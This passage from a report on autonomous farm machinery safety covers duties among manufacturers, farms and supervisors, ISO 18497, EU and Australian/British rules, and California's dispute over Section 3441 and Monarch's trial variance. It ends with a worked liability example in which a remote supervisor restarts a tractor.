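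That rate does not carry over to farms, because it reflects how the whole mine is run as much as how safe the truck is. The mining company decides who may enter. Other vehicles in the driverless area carry transmitters, so a truck receives their positions before its own sensors could detect them. Staff in a control room watch the traffic throughout the shift, and the trucks follow mapped, maintained roads. On a farm, a walker or a curious child may come near the tractor without a transmitter.

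The causes of collisions at mines apply to farms better than the collision rate does. In 2014, a water cart in Western Australia turned across the path of a driverless truck, which braked too late to avoid hitting it. The state's mining regulator attributed the collision partly to poor control of changes to the mapped roads. The cart's driver had not known which way the truck would go.

In February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine ran into a parked truck at low speed. The press blamed a loss of Wi-Fi, but the company denied that the autonomous system had failed. A month later, two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine after heavy rain.

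Better recognition of people would probably not have prevented any of these collisions. Farms also have wet ground, weak signals and outdated maps, usually with no one in a control room to notice. A manufacturer should therefore include these causes in its first fault tree and test them by changing the map, cutting the connection and wetting the ground, one at a time and together.

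## Duties of the manufacturer, the farm and the supervisor

A mining company handles the work around its driverless trucks itself, but on a farm that work is divided among the manufacturer, the dealer, the family and whoever is supervising by phone that night. If each assumes that another has checked the crop for people, the check won't get done.

The table shows a workable division of tasks. Some entries are legal duties in some countries, and the rest are good practice.

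| Who | Before work | During work |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Remove hazards, test the protection, state the operating limits and residual risks | Track incidents, correct faults, train any staff who review stops |
| Implement maker | State the implement's size, weight and moving parts, and which machines may pull it | Tell farms and tractor makers about faults |
| Dealer | Check that the machine suits the farm, set it up, train the supervisor | Repair and recalibrate sensors, pass incident reports to the manufacturer |
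| Farm business | Assess the field, draw the operating zone, control access, write an emergency plan | Keep the map up to date, give the supervisor time to do the job |
| Supervisor | Walk round the machine, check the weather, the ground and who is nearby | Answer alerts, restart only with a clear view, stop if in doubt |
| Workers and visitors | Find out where the machine is working and how to stop it | Stay out of the zone, report near misses |

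Grain Producers Australia assigns similar tasks to manufacturers, importers, distributors and farms, but has no separate entry for implement makers. It recommends that everyone involved agree on their roles, because many tasks depend on information from others. For example, a farm cannot apply a slope limit until the manufacturer has stated one. The last row of the table is the weakest, because a young child has no duties and a walker may not know that a nearby tractor is driverless.

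### What ISO 18497-1 covers

ISO 18497-1 contains general design principles for autonomous farm machines, covering operator presence, start-up, modes, visual and audible indications, monitoring and faults. It also covers alarms, labels and the information that comes with the machine. Its three companion parts deal with obstacles, operating zones and testing.

A tractor that can run with or without a driver shows why a designer needs all of these. The driving system has to detect whether somebody is in the seat or on the steps, because setting off could throw that person under a wheel. Starting the tractor has to require a deliberate action, so that a phone in someone's pocket cannot set it moving. An indicator light should show the mode, since a parked tractor looks like one that has stopped until dust clears.

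The alarm before movement has to last long enough for people to get away. Suppose someone is kneeling behind the middle of a 10 m cultivator. If they take two seconds to react and then move at 1 m/s, they need seven seconds to get past its end, so a short beep would not give them enough time.

ISO applies the word "autonomous" to functions, not whole machines. A tractor can steer itself while a person controls the height of the cultivator, so a farm can't tell from the label which jobs remain with a person. ISO counts starting or stopping a function as operator interaction, but not preparing or programming the machine. Drawing the operating zone therefore doesn't count, even though a boundary across a footpath could be a more serious mistake than any the operator makes.

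Other terms can cause confusion in a contract. ISO's final draft defines a "supervisory system" as a system that makes decisions for the machine, whereas in European law a supervisor is a person. The draft defines "situational awareness" as something the machine computes, but Grain Producers Australia uses it to mean what a person needs before restarting a machine remotely. A contract that requires "supervision with situational awareness" could therefore refer to either software or a farmer using a phone.

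### How a warning passes risk to the farm

ISO 18497-1 includes guidance on what manufacturers should tell users about safe working practices and residual risks. This information is useful, but each warning can also add to the farm's duties.

To protect a person lying in a gap in the wheat, as in the earlier example, the manufacturer could limit the machine to 2.8 mph in standing crop so that it can stop in time. Or the manufacturer could allow a normal harvesting speed and write "Make sure that nobody is in the crop" in the manual. The speed limit is built into the machine and works every day, but the warning protects people only if somebody searches the field before each job, perhaps with a drone, and nobody walks in afterwards.

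Manufacturers often have good reasons to give a warning, because farmers know things that manufacturers cannot, such as where the neighbours' children play. But a warning should cover only the risks that remain after the manufacturer has done what it reasonably can to reduce them. Buyers should ask for a list of these residual risks before they sign, with the task that each one creates. A farm can plan and cost a task such as "search the crop before starting", but not an instruction as vague as "use with caution".

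### What changes in Europe in January 2027

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is law and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Dealers may keep selling machines that were placed on the market under the old rules before that date. The final draft of ISO 18497-1 has an annex that links it to the old directive, so a manufacturer that follows the standard might still not comply with the new law.

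The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to put safe design first, protective measures second and warnings last. They must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and ensure that foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. Pressing "resume" out of habit after 150 false stops is a foreseeable error for a supervisor, and an instruction in the manual to look carefully would be weak protection against it.

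Depending on the risk assessment, an autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both. Enclosing a square field of 16 hectares would take 1.6 km of protection, so most manufacturers will choose detection. The requirement covers obstacles that could endanger people, domestic animals or the safe operation of the machine, so it would usually not cover a fawn in long grass.

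The law allows for imperfect sensors. If an objective can't be met with the state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. This is realistic, but it leaves manufacturers and authorities to argue about what counts as close enough.

The machine must also have a supervisory function where this is relevant. The European Union defines it as remote surveillance that does not have to be permanent, through a device that receives information and alerts and gives limited orders. The supervisor may use it only to:

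- stop the machine;
- start it;
- move it to a safe position and a safe state.

These actions must be possible only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. The control system must still perform the safety functions itself, whatever the supervisor orders. On a machine that the law covers, Sabanto's 60-second override would be hard to reconcile with these requirements, as would an app that lets the supervisor change the working depth.

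The supervisor must receive a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and position. The video that arrived 86 seconds late near Winnipeg would not meet this requirement. Video that arrives on time might also fall short if the implement's frame hides the ground behind it, so manufacturers may need to fit a rear camera on the implement.

The requirement that a machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive could cause trouble in places with poor phone coverage. Under a strict reading, every lost connection would stop the machine, which could happen 40 times a shift in the earlier example. A looser reading would treat the function as active during a short gap in the connection. The requirement gives no time limit, so manufacturers need guidance before they choose one.

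The law requires manufacturers to design machines to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", so they cannot rely on someone watching a screen all night to keep a machine safe. Some farms may demand more of their supervisors than the law lets manufacturers assume.

### Safety software that keeps learning

The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment organisation, called a notified body, to be involved before a safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" goes on sale. This stricter procedure also applies to a self-evolving safety system built into a machine, but not to the rest of the machine.

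Most farm cameras use software that engineers train before the sale and leave unchanged until the next update. Whether this software counts as self-evolving makes a large difference. The European Union requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after it goes on the market, which suggests that a self-evolving system is one that keeps changing during use. A fixed neural network that detects people would then not count, even though it can miss a child just as easily as one that keeps learning.

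A person detector sold separately is on a second list. Manufacturers can usually certify products on this list themselves if they follow the right harmonised standards. A fixed detector that a robot maker builds for its own robot does not seem to be on either list. The CE mark therefore does not prove that an outside body has tested how well the machine detects people. Buyers can ask which organisation assessed the machine and what it examined.

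Self-evolving machines must stay within their defined task and movement space. They must also record data on safety decisions made by software, and the manufacturer must ensure that this data is kept for a year. Every machine must have a log of safety software versions that covers five years. Both records are only for authorities to check compliance, so a farm that wants them after a near miss should arrange access in its purchase contract.

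The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds further duties. As adopted in 2024, it classed AI as high-risk if it was a safety component of a machine that needed outside assessment. Changes made in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products until August 2028. Machine makers had also pressed for the Machinery Regulation to govern AI safety in their products instead, and the changes appear to partly do this. The delay does not change the Machinery Regulation's starting date, so robot makers have to comply with that law first.

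### Why most tractors are outside the new law

The Machinery Regulation excludes agricultural tractors covered by Regulation 167/2013, which requires an authority to approve each type of tractor before the manufacturer sells it. The requirements include rules on brakes, seats, controls and the driver's view, and are written for tractors with a driver. Regulation 167/2013 defines a tractor as a vehicle with at least two axles and a design speed of at least 6 km/h, built mainly to pull, push, carry or power equipment.

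| Machine | Main European safety law |
|---|---|
| Driverless combine | Machinery Regulation |
| Weeding robot that cannot exceed 3 mph | Machinery Regulation |
| Tractor that can also work without a driver | Tractor type-approval |
| Cultivator behind that tractor | Machinery Regulation |
| Driverless kit for an existing tractor | Depends on whether the kit counts as tractor equipment |

Because of this split, a 400 kg robot must prevent its supervisor from restarting it without a view of its working area, but the Machinery Regulation does not require this of a 20-tonne tractor, even though the tractor is far more dangerous. Type-approval law could include similar rules. Until it does, buyers can write the requirements for the supervisory function into the contract.

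The Machinery Regulation places its duties on those who make and sell machines, while national law governs how farms use them. However, a farm takes on a manufacturer's duties for a change it makes to a machine if the maker did not plan for that change, the change creates a new hazard, and the farm has to alter the safety controls to deal with it. Adding a powered cutter that needs its own emergency stop to a robot might meet these conditions, but bolting on a toolbox would not.

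### A tractor with another maker's implement

Farms routinely pull one company's implement with another company's tractor. This mostly works when a person is driving, because the driver notices that the new cultivator is wider or takes longer to stop. An autonomous driving system needs some way to get this information.

Suppose a 20-tonne tractor can brake at 2 m/s² on its own and needs 9.9 m to stop from 12 mph. The farm attaches a 10-tonne implement without brakes, raised on its wheels for a turn. The same braking force must now slow 30 tonnes, so deceleration falls to 1.3 m/s² and the stopping distance grows to 13.5 m. If the software still uses 9.9 m, the tractor may hit someone it detected at 12 m. The tractor maker didn't choose the implement, the implement maker didn't write the software, and the farm may not know that the software relies on a set stopping distance.

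The European Union requires that an autonomous machine and its towed equipment not endanger people or domestic animals when they move together. The instructions for both must explain how to assemble and use them safely. But if the towing machine is a tractor, these requirements apply only to the implement, whose maker cannot make the tractor brake earlier.

Deere allows its autonomy kit to work only with its own tillage tools, so one company controls the whole combination of tractor and tool and cannot blame another for the stopping distance. The farm has less choice as a result, and may have to replace a good cultivator because another company made it.

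A shared data link would keep more of that choice. Many tractors and implements already communicate through a common standard, ISOBUS. The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), an association of manufacturers, tests whether products work together. It also runs Tractor Implement Management, a system that lets an implement such as a baler control the tractor's speed. The two machines check each other's digital certificates first, so an untested implement cannot take control.

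Driverless tractors could use a similar check. The implement would send the tractor its width, length and weight, and the time its moving parts take to stop. If any figure was missing, the tractor would not operate without a driver. The implement maker would be responsible for the figures, and the tractor maker for how the software used them. The farm would still have to check for things the data would not show, such as a bent frame or half a tonne of extra weights.

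Industry bodies are working on parts of this. Happich and colleagues describe joint groups at AEF and VDMA (the German machinery association) that are drawing up a common functional architecture, realistic work scenarios and a set of objects that sensors must detect. They want a shared description of the operational design domain to connect these with risk analysis and liability. According to Grain Producers Australia, a project team at CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, worked on the revision that split ISO 18497 into several parts.

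Common scenarios would let a cultivator maker and a tractor maker run the same test, but would not settle who must run it. The simplest rule is that whoever advertises a combination of machines as suitable for driverless work must test it. If nobody advertises it for this use, the farm should keep a driver in the cab.

### The Australian and British codes

Farms in Australia and Britain can use codes of practice written for autonomous field machines. Farming and machinery organisations produced the Australian code, with contributions from AGCO, CNH, John Deere and Kubota. It covers field machines on farms but not drones, forestry or public roads. It aims to make these machines at least as safe as those with drivers, even when communications fail.

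The British code BS 8646:2023 covers agriculture and horticulture. According to Harper Adams University's *Academic specialists feed into new code of practice for autonomous vehicles* (2023), it sets out risk management processes and the roles of those who own, operate, design and make the machines. BSI's *New guidance launches to support safe and secure use of crop robots* also lists importers, distributors and government agencies among the code's intended readers.

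The two codes share a purpose, but general safety law creates most of the binding duties in both countries. The table compares the Australian recommendations with the legal duties that British farms have whether or not they follow BS 8646.

| Task | Australian code | General British safety law |
|---|---|---|
| Site assessment | Assess the site and its surroundings, and record the risks and controls | Assess risks to workers and others; write down the main findings if there are five or more employees |
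| Signs | Include signs in the plan for controlling access | Put up signs where a significant risk remains after other measures |
| Exclusion of people | Control access by people, animals and vehicles | Protect people who are not employees, as far as reasonably practicable |
| Training | Check each person's competence before work starts, and document it | Train those who use work equipment or supervise its use |
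| Emergency plan | Plan how to close off the zone and shut the machine down, and hold drills | Have procedures for serious and imminent danger |

The Australian code is more specific about autonomous machines. The risks it lists include approaching a failed machine, restarting a machine remotely without being able to judge the situation, and losing trained staff. It also forbids tampering with safety systems and requires calibration and testing after a repair, so a farmer who replaces a broken camera should not send the tractor straight back to work.

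The code's legal weight is less clear. It describes codes of practice as admissible in court to help show what was "reasonably practicable". In Australia, that status belongs to codes a minister has approved. Grain Central reported that Grain Producers Australia had begun talks to seek formal endorsement from the Western Australian government. It also reported that the organisations behind the code later agreed to a three-year partnership, partly to raise awareness of autonomous machinery.

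### Which duties a farm can carry out

A duty protects people only if the person who has it has the information, means and time to carry it out. Some of the duties above clearly meet these conditions, but even a careful farmer could not carry out others.

| Duty | Can a family farm do it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Map the field and find its hazards | Yes | Operating limits given as numbers |
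| Tell staff and neighbours when the machine will run | Yes | An automatic message from the app |
| Keep adults off private land | Mostly | Closed gates, and signs with a phone number |
| Keep walkers off a public footpath | No | Leaving the path out of the zone |
| Check that the sensors still detect a person | Yes, roughly | A dummy and a test procedure from the manufacturer |
| Watch for every hazard all night | No | On-board detection and a shorter job |
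| Judge whether a software update is safe | No | Test results from the manufacturer |

Grain Producers Australia tells farms to write a project management plan, and its outline has 51 headings and five appendices. If each heading took an hour, the plan would take 51 hours, or about six or seven eight-hour nights of a tractor working alone. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a machine that works 70 shifts a year.

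Knowing what to write in the plan is harder. About ten of the headings cover topics that only the manufacturer can explain, such as redundancy, control-system flowcharts and safety integrity levels. Much of the code comes from mining, where companies have engineers who can write such a plan, but a family farm would probably copy the answers from a brochure. It would be better if manufacturers completed those pages, so that farmers could spend their time planning for gates, slopes and people.

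Training has a similar problem on a farm run by one couple. The code expects supervisors to confirm that workers are competent and management to approve work instructions, so each partner may end up approving the other. A dealer could instead spend an hour watching them set up a job, respond to a false alarm and refuse to restart when the picture is unclear, which would be better evidence of competence than a signed form.

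A farm can easily hold an emergency drill before the season starts. Everyone on the farm can stand at the gate, press the stop button and agree who will call the fire service and who will keep people away from the machine. They may also find that only one person has the app's password, so nobody else can log in when that person is away.

Supervisors have the least realistic duties, because conditions change after they decide. For spraying, Grain Producers Australia considers the person who mixes the pesticide and starts the machine legally responsible for the application. That is fair if the wind is already strong when the job starts, but not if it rises at two in the morning and the sprayer cannot measure it. The manufacturer should fit a sensor that stops the spraying when the wind is too strong, or the farm should have someone there.

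Public footpaths are hard for a different reason, since the farm knows about the danger but has no right to remove the people. Suppose a path 2 m wide crosses the middle of the square 16-hectare field. The farm could leave a strip about 22 m wide out of the zone, which allows 9.9 m for stopping on each side of the path. The strip covers 0.9 hectares, or 5% to 6% of the field, and a driver can till it in a few minutes. The driver also has to take the tractor across the path, because the strip divides the zone in two.

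This costs little and protects walkers who stay on the path. But a dog may run off the path and a child may follow, so the tractor must still detect people on both sides of it.

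## Working near people without an operator: California's rule and the dispute over it

A farm can protect people from a driverless tractor by keeping them out of the field, or it can let them work there and rely on the tractor to detect them and stop. Keeping people out doesn't require proof that the sensors work, but it means nobody can work in the field while the tractor runs.

Keeping people out of the field is harder for some jobs than for others. A tractor pulling a 10 m cultivator at 12 mph tills the square 16-hectare field in about 50 minutes, and hardly anyone has a reason to be there. A vineyard tractor that mows one 2.4 m row at a time at 3.1 mph needs more than 13 hours for the same area, and pruners or pickers may need to be among the vines that day. Some jobs are impossible in an empty field. Berg (2022) points out in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*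 that crews walk beside tractors and trailers to harvest lettuce and broccoli or lay irrigation lines.

California grows many crops of this kind, and its safety code requires an operator at the controls. Federal law has no such requirement. Manufacturers and growers have been trying to change the California rule since 2018.

### The operator rule and its slow-vehicle exception

Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, enforces rules written by a separate Standards Board. The governor appoints the board's seven members. Section 3441(b) of the code requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may ride somewhere other than the driver's seat if the controls are within reach.

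The code allows an operator to be off the machine only if it is guided by a furrow. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment* lists the main conditions:

- The machine travels at 2 mph or less.
- The operator has a good view of its course and of any employees nearby.
- The operator is within 10 feet (3 m) of the controls and can reach them without climbing over anything.

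A machine moving at 2 mph covers 10 feet in 3.4 seconds, so the operator has to walk with it all day and the exception saves no labour.

Berg, then a deputy chief of Cal/OSHA, traces the rule to about 1960, though critics often call it a relic of the 1970s. According to Agri-Pulse, it was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving machines. An empty cab removes both dangers to the driver, so growers have a point when they call the rule outdated. But an operator at the controls also watches for people on foot, and the dispute is about whether cameras can do that as well as an operator can.

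### The petitions of 2018 and 2021

In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) petitioned the Cal/OSHA Standards Board to allow operators to be off the machine if they used it "in accordance with manufacturers' instructions and guidance". This would in effect have let each manufacturer write its own safety rule. Cal/OSHA recommended denying the petition because it had very little data on the safety of such equipment. The *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* would have set up an advisory committee, but Berg records that the Board denied the petition in May 2019.

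Monarch Tractor made a more specific request in December 2021. It proposed 500 hours of work with an operator on board, then 500 hours without one, with no injuries or close calls. It also offered warning signs, emergency stop buttons on three sides of the tractor, and a full stop before any person came within 7 feet (2.1 m).

An inspector could check the 7-foot commitment with a tape measure, which makes it a big improvement on a requirement to follow the manual. To meet that commitment while traveling at 3.1 mph, the tractor needs a detection range of roughly 5 m, as calculated earlier for a slow machine.

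The promise also has practical problems. In a vineyard with rows 2.4 m apart, a worker in the middle of the next row is only 1.8 m from the side of a tractor 1.2 m wide. The tractor would have to stop whenever it passed that person, so a crew would need to keep an empty row between themselves and the machine. With wider equipment, 7 feet (2.1 m) is too little, because Monarch measured the clearance from the tractor whatever implement was attached. A 10 m cultivator sticks out 3.5 m on each side and could hit someone outside the protected radius.

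Monarch supported its petition with 590 hours of autonomous work, 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. Berg judged this too little data to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a "sentient operator" at the controls. Having no injuries in 590 hours is compatible with a true rate of one every 200 hours or so, and the detection count excludes anyone the cameras missed. Berg's evaluation does not give the number of different people detected or how close they came. It also gives no injury rate for ordinary drivers, so Monarch had no target.

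The Cal/OSHA Standards Board's own staff were more favourable and recommended a committee to discuss matters such as benchmarks for detecting employees, rules for restarting and protection against interference. The Board sided with Cal/OSHA instead and called new rules premature while Monarch's trial was still running. The vote on 16 June 2022 was 4–3, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). Two members affiliated with unions criticised Monarch for leaving unions out of the trial.

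### A five-year trial permit

The trial ran under a temporary experimental variance, a permit to depart from a safety rule to test an alternative. Cal/OSHA granted it on 6 August 2021 after nineteen months of information gathering and negotiation. It covered three tractors, identified by serial number, at two vineyards in northern California.

The tractors could travel at no more than 3.1 mph. They had to give a warning when they detected a person 5 to 10 m ahead, slow down at 2 to 5 m, and stop before the person came within 7 feet. Monarch had to test the detection system in the field before each working day.

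The permit had three stages:

| Stage | Length | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| One | 500 hours or one year, whichever came later | A trained operator on the tractor at all times |
| Two | Another 500 hours, with work in all four seasons | A remote operator on site, who answered alerts and checked the video at least twice an hour |
| Three | Until the permit ended | A remote operator on site with live video, and safety data every six months |

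During stage two, before restarting a tractor after an emergency stop, the remote operator had to speak to someone standing with the machine and confirm that no worker was in danger. Checking the video alone was not enough. This requirement is stricter than those for the remote restarts that tractor makers offer elsewhere, and it addresses the risk that a worker is hidden behind an implement.

Monarch's permit allowed workers in the field with the tractor but required them to have training and wear high-visibility vests. It banned them from lying down in the field, and from wearing headphones unless they needed them for work. The precautions were sensible for an experiment, but they also excluded the people who are hardest to detect. Even a perfect result would have shown only that the tractor could stop for trained, upright adults in bright clothing.

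For stage one, Cal/OSHA accepted 500 hours that Monarch had already completed, and it approved stage two in January 2022. When Cal/OSHA staff visited a field on 17 February, they found that the workers had been removed. Berg wrote that this defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to see whether the tractor could avoid workers, and that the conditions needed revising.

The permit's design may have contributed, because a single close call could keep Monarch from advancing to the next stage. That gave the company a good reason to keep everyone away. A better permit would have required a minimum number of encounters, first with dummies and then with people. It would have treated a reported close call as a result to investigate, though a serious failure could still have ended the trial.

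The permit was due to expire on 6 August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it. By then, Monarch had laid off its workforce. The Mendocino Voice (2026) found state notices of 97 layoffs dated 19 November 2025. *Monarch Tractor* (2026) reports that a dealer sued the company, alleging that its tractors were "unable to operate autonomously", that Monarch denied this, and that two more dealers filed similar suits. According to a January 2026 court filing, Monarch had handed over its assets for the benefit of its creditors, an alternative to bankruptcy. In April, Bloomberg, citing two unnamed people, reported that Caterpillar had bought Monarch. Thorpe, in *Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor*, notes that neither company had announced the purchase.

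### The memo of August 2024

In August 2024, Cal/OSHA's new chief, Debra Lee, told the Board in a memo that the agency no longer opposed autonomous farm vehicles altogether. She wrote that driverless machines could work as long as no workers were in the "zone of danger".

In California's safety law, the "zone of danger" is the area in which a hazard could reach an employee. Judges in safety appeals also ask whether employees could predictably enter the area, even by mistake. The size of the zone therefore depends on trust in the driving system. The zone is the space the tractor needs to stop if its sensors are reliable, but everywhere the tractor might go if nobody has shown that they are. Agri-Pulse says the memo in practice limits robots to empty fields.

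Angela Godwin, the agricultural commissioner of Mendocino County, told The Mendocino Voice that Cal/OSHA has authority over places of employment, and that a field with no employees in it isn't one. In her view, this reasoning applies to the six robots that treat 200 acres of vines with ultraviolet light near Hopland at night, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed her interpretation.

Growers had reason to be unsure when the rule applied. ISHN's *Equipment makers want Cal/OSHA to change ag equipment regulation* (2018) reports that Cal/OSHA was already applying it only when workers were in the field. But in 2022 Berg wrote that any employer running a self-driving tractor with neither an operator at the controls nor a variance was breaking the law. The memo restored the narrower reading.

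That reading leaves a gap, because a walker or a neighbour's child may be in a field without making it a workplace. On Godwin's reasoning, a 20-tonne tractor could run driverless past a footpath, but a small robot could not do so beside a trained vineyard worker.

Lee proposed starting with a small class of machines in fields with workers in them. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* gives the limits as under 500 pounds (227 kg), under 20 horsepower and at most 2 mph. The proposal also included bumpers that work independently of the other sensors, and records of near misses.

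The physics supports these limits. At 2 mph, a 500-pound machine has about 90 joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as an adult walking briskly. A 20-tonne tractor at 12 mph has more than 3,000 times as much. With the braking assumed earlier, a bumper that gives way by 20 cm is enough to stop the small machine in time, even if the camera has misidentified a person as a post. The bumper offers less protection to a hand caught in a powered tool.

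However, very few machines on sale would qualify. The robots near Hopland weigh about 900 pounds, and Monarch's tractor had 40 horsepower. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* objects that commercial models travel at 8 to 12 mph. A single limit on kinetic energy would be more flexible, since a 900-pound robot at 1.5 mph has about the same energy as a 500-pound robot at 2 mph. The Board would still need a weight limit to protect anyone who falls under the wheels.

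### Four options for a new rule

On 21 November 2024, the Board ordered its staff to convene an advisory committee and plan how to collect data. Growers, manufacturers, unions, farmworker groups, regulators and engineers met three times in 2025, ending with a field demonstration in Salinas in August. The staff then wrote a report with four options, which came before the Board on 20 November 2025. The options document was still not public at the end of August 2026, according to The Mendocino Voice, but Agri-Pulse has described its contents.

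| Option | What it would allow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines only | Light, slow, low-powered machines in fields with people | Excludes almost everything on sale |
| Supervised testing | Testing with a safety driver or an observer nearby | Saves no labour until the testing ends |
| Approval before sale | Any machine that Cal/OSHA has reviewed, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses | Needs many expert reviewers |
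| No new rule | Empty fields, plus individual variances | Leaves the lack of data as it is |

The option for supervised testing loosely follows the state's rules for driverless road vehicles. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* describes three phases: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles per phase. At 3.1 mph, a vineyard tractor would need about 16,000 hours to drive that far, or 29 years at 70 eight-hour shifts a year. A farm version should count encounters with people instead of miles.

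Approval before sale would be the most useful option for a worker who shares a row with a large tractor, because someone outside the company would have examined that model, but it would also be the slowest. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers told the Board that hundreds of applications could overwhelm Cal/OSHA, and that manufacturers update their systems every few years. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, said that young companies raise money on 18-month timelines and would fail if they had to wait a year or more for a permit. Monarch waited 19 months for permission to run three tractors.

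### The arguments over safety and data

The California Farm Bureau's best argument is that a driverless tractor has no operator on board to injure. Its policy director, Bryan Little, called the technology "the ultimate engineering control" in Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*, because removing the operator eliminates the hazard. Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables on the Central Coast, makes a similar case for driverless spraying, since nobody has to wear a protective suit or risk exposure.

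This is true for the person who used to drive, but workers on foot remain near a moving tractor and lose the driver who was watching for them. The Farm Bureau's argument is therefore weakest for harvesting with a crew and strongest for spraying and mowing, which a farm can schedule for when the field is empty. The 2024 memo already allows tractors to work without an operator in that case.

Little also points out that the ban covers farms but not parks or roadsides, where similar machines already run without a rider. This inconsistency is hard to defend, but it doesn't show that the machines are safe in either place. The state could collect data on the machines already running in parks and along roadsides.

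Manufacturers and growers want the Board to accept machines that meet international standards. Cal/OSHA would then not have to review every model, and companies could sell the same machine in California as elsewhere. But the standards set no acceptable rate of missed detections, and the Board's staff noted in both petitions that the 2018 version had no specific benchmarks. The Board could accept the standards for general design and add its own minimum requirement for detecting people.

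Tim Bucher, chief executive of Agtonomy, which automates existing tractors, would rather reinterpret the rule. In Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025), he argues that artificial intelligence now controls vehicles at least as well as humans do and "should be considered an operator". If the Board agreed, farms could immediately run driverless tractors among workers. But the Board would be assuming what Cal/OSHA wants manufacturers to prove, and requiring an operator would no longer ensure that a person was watching.

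Unions have the strongest reason to insist on evidence, because their members would be in the field. A picker told to work beside a driverless tractor can't easily refuse. Rob Carrion, who represents Operating Engineers Local 3 on the committee, argued that more information on incidents and near misses would lead to better decisions. Critics suspect that unions mainly want to protect tractor drivers' jobs, and Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* reports that labour advocates have raised concerns about job losses as well as safety. Both concerns can be sincere, and the request for near-miss records is reasonable whatever the motive.

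Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that unions want data from Californian farms, but "that data cannot be collected under existing law". The UFW Foundation and the CRLA Foundation, which speak for farmworkers, did not answer the newspaper's questions about this.

Miiller is right about ordinary farms but overstates the legal obstacle. Monarch's variance allowed driverless tractors to work among trained workers, and the data are missing because the workers weren't there. The practical obstacle is still serious, since only Monarch had obtained such a variance by the time of the staff report, although Agtonomy had applied for one in January 2025. Agtonomy's finance chief, Karen Carte, nevertheless preferred no new rule and better use of the existing variances.

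John Shutske, the farm-safety specialist who has called for near-miss records, told the committee that engineers need to know not only a machine's hours of operation but also what it encountered, how its safety functions responded and in what conditions. He suggested that companies could pool these records anonymously, sorted by type of work and sensor. Shutske and other safety experts also want design standards, clear boundaries, rules for notifying workers, and a final performance review for models that will operate near people.

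This is the most convincing proposal, because it concentrates scrutiny on the machines that need it. Its weakness is that someone still has to run the early machines near people, and someone has to pay for the reviews. Manufacturers could first test the machines with dummies in every posture and crop, then run them at 2 mph beside informed volunteers, with an observer holding a stop button. Unions could help choose the tests and see the results. The Board would need to decide beforehand how many encounters are enough, or demands for more data could continue indefinitely.

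### Where the rule stands

Accounts of the Board meeting on 20 November 2025 differ in emphasis. According to AEM's *California Advocacy*, the Board declined to vote on the recommendation and told the committee to find a faster and more suitable solution. Agri-Pulse reports that the chair, Joseph Alioto, called the report purely informational and ruled out any decision soon. AEM had lobbied against the proposals, so its description of the outcome as a "reset" may be optimistic.

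The Mendocino Voice found that none of the Cal/OSHA Standards Board's agendas from January to August 2026 included the subject. The Board then scheduled an online stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026. Its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists this as a first meeting, although the earlier committee had met three times, and lists the sections of the code to be discussed as "TBD".

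Section 3441(b) has not changed. Under Cal/OSHA's current reading, a California grower can send a driverless tractor into a field with no employees in it. Before a crew walks in, the grower has to stop the tractor or put an operator at the controls, unless Cal/OSHA has granted the farm a variance.

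## Who is liable after an accident

California's rule keeps most driverless tractors away from farmworkers, but people walk up to tractors that have only paused. If one starts moving again and injures someone, who pays depends on the country, whether the victim works for the farm, and what the machine recorded.

### An invented accident

Suppose a 20-tonne tractor is pulling a 10 m cultivator on a dry September evening. The supervisor is at home, 5 km away, and has already cleared 11 false stops. At 9:40 pm, dust hides the ground ahead, so the tractor makes a protective stop. A colleague arriving with fuel sees it standing still, assumes it has finished, and steps in front of the cultivator to pull out some straw.

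The dust does not clear, so the app sends the supervisor a picture from the rear camera, whose lens is dusty. The picture is 20 seconds old and shows a grey smudge beside the cultivator. The caption reads "Low visibility. No obstacle detected. Resume?" The supervisor looks at the picture for three seconds and presses "resume". The tractor sounds its horn for two seconds and sets off, and the cultivator breaks the worker's pelvis. Treatment, lost wages and care cost 1 million dollars or euros.

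The worker was standing halfway along the cultivator, 1.5 m in front of its frame. If the tractor accelerated at 0.5 m/s², the frame would have reached him 2.4 seconds after the tractor started moving and 4.4 seconds after the horn started. He needed about seven seconds to get clear, as in the earlier example of a 10 m cultivator. A five-second horn would have given him just enough time.

| Party | What they did | What they knew | What would have prevented the injury |
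|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Allowed a restart after one blurred picture, and chose a two-second horn | Dust covers lenses, and people get used to false stops | Disabling "resume" without clear views from every side |
| Farm business | Sent someone with fuel without telling the supervisor | Both would be dealing with the same tractor that evening | A rule that people call the supervisor before approaching |
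| Supervisor | Pressed "resume" after three seconds | The picture was unclear | Phoning the colleague, or driving over |
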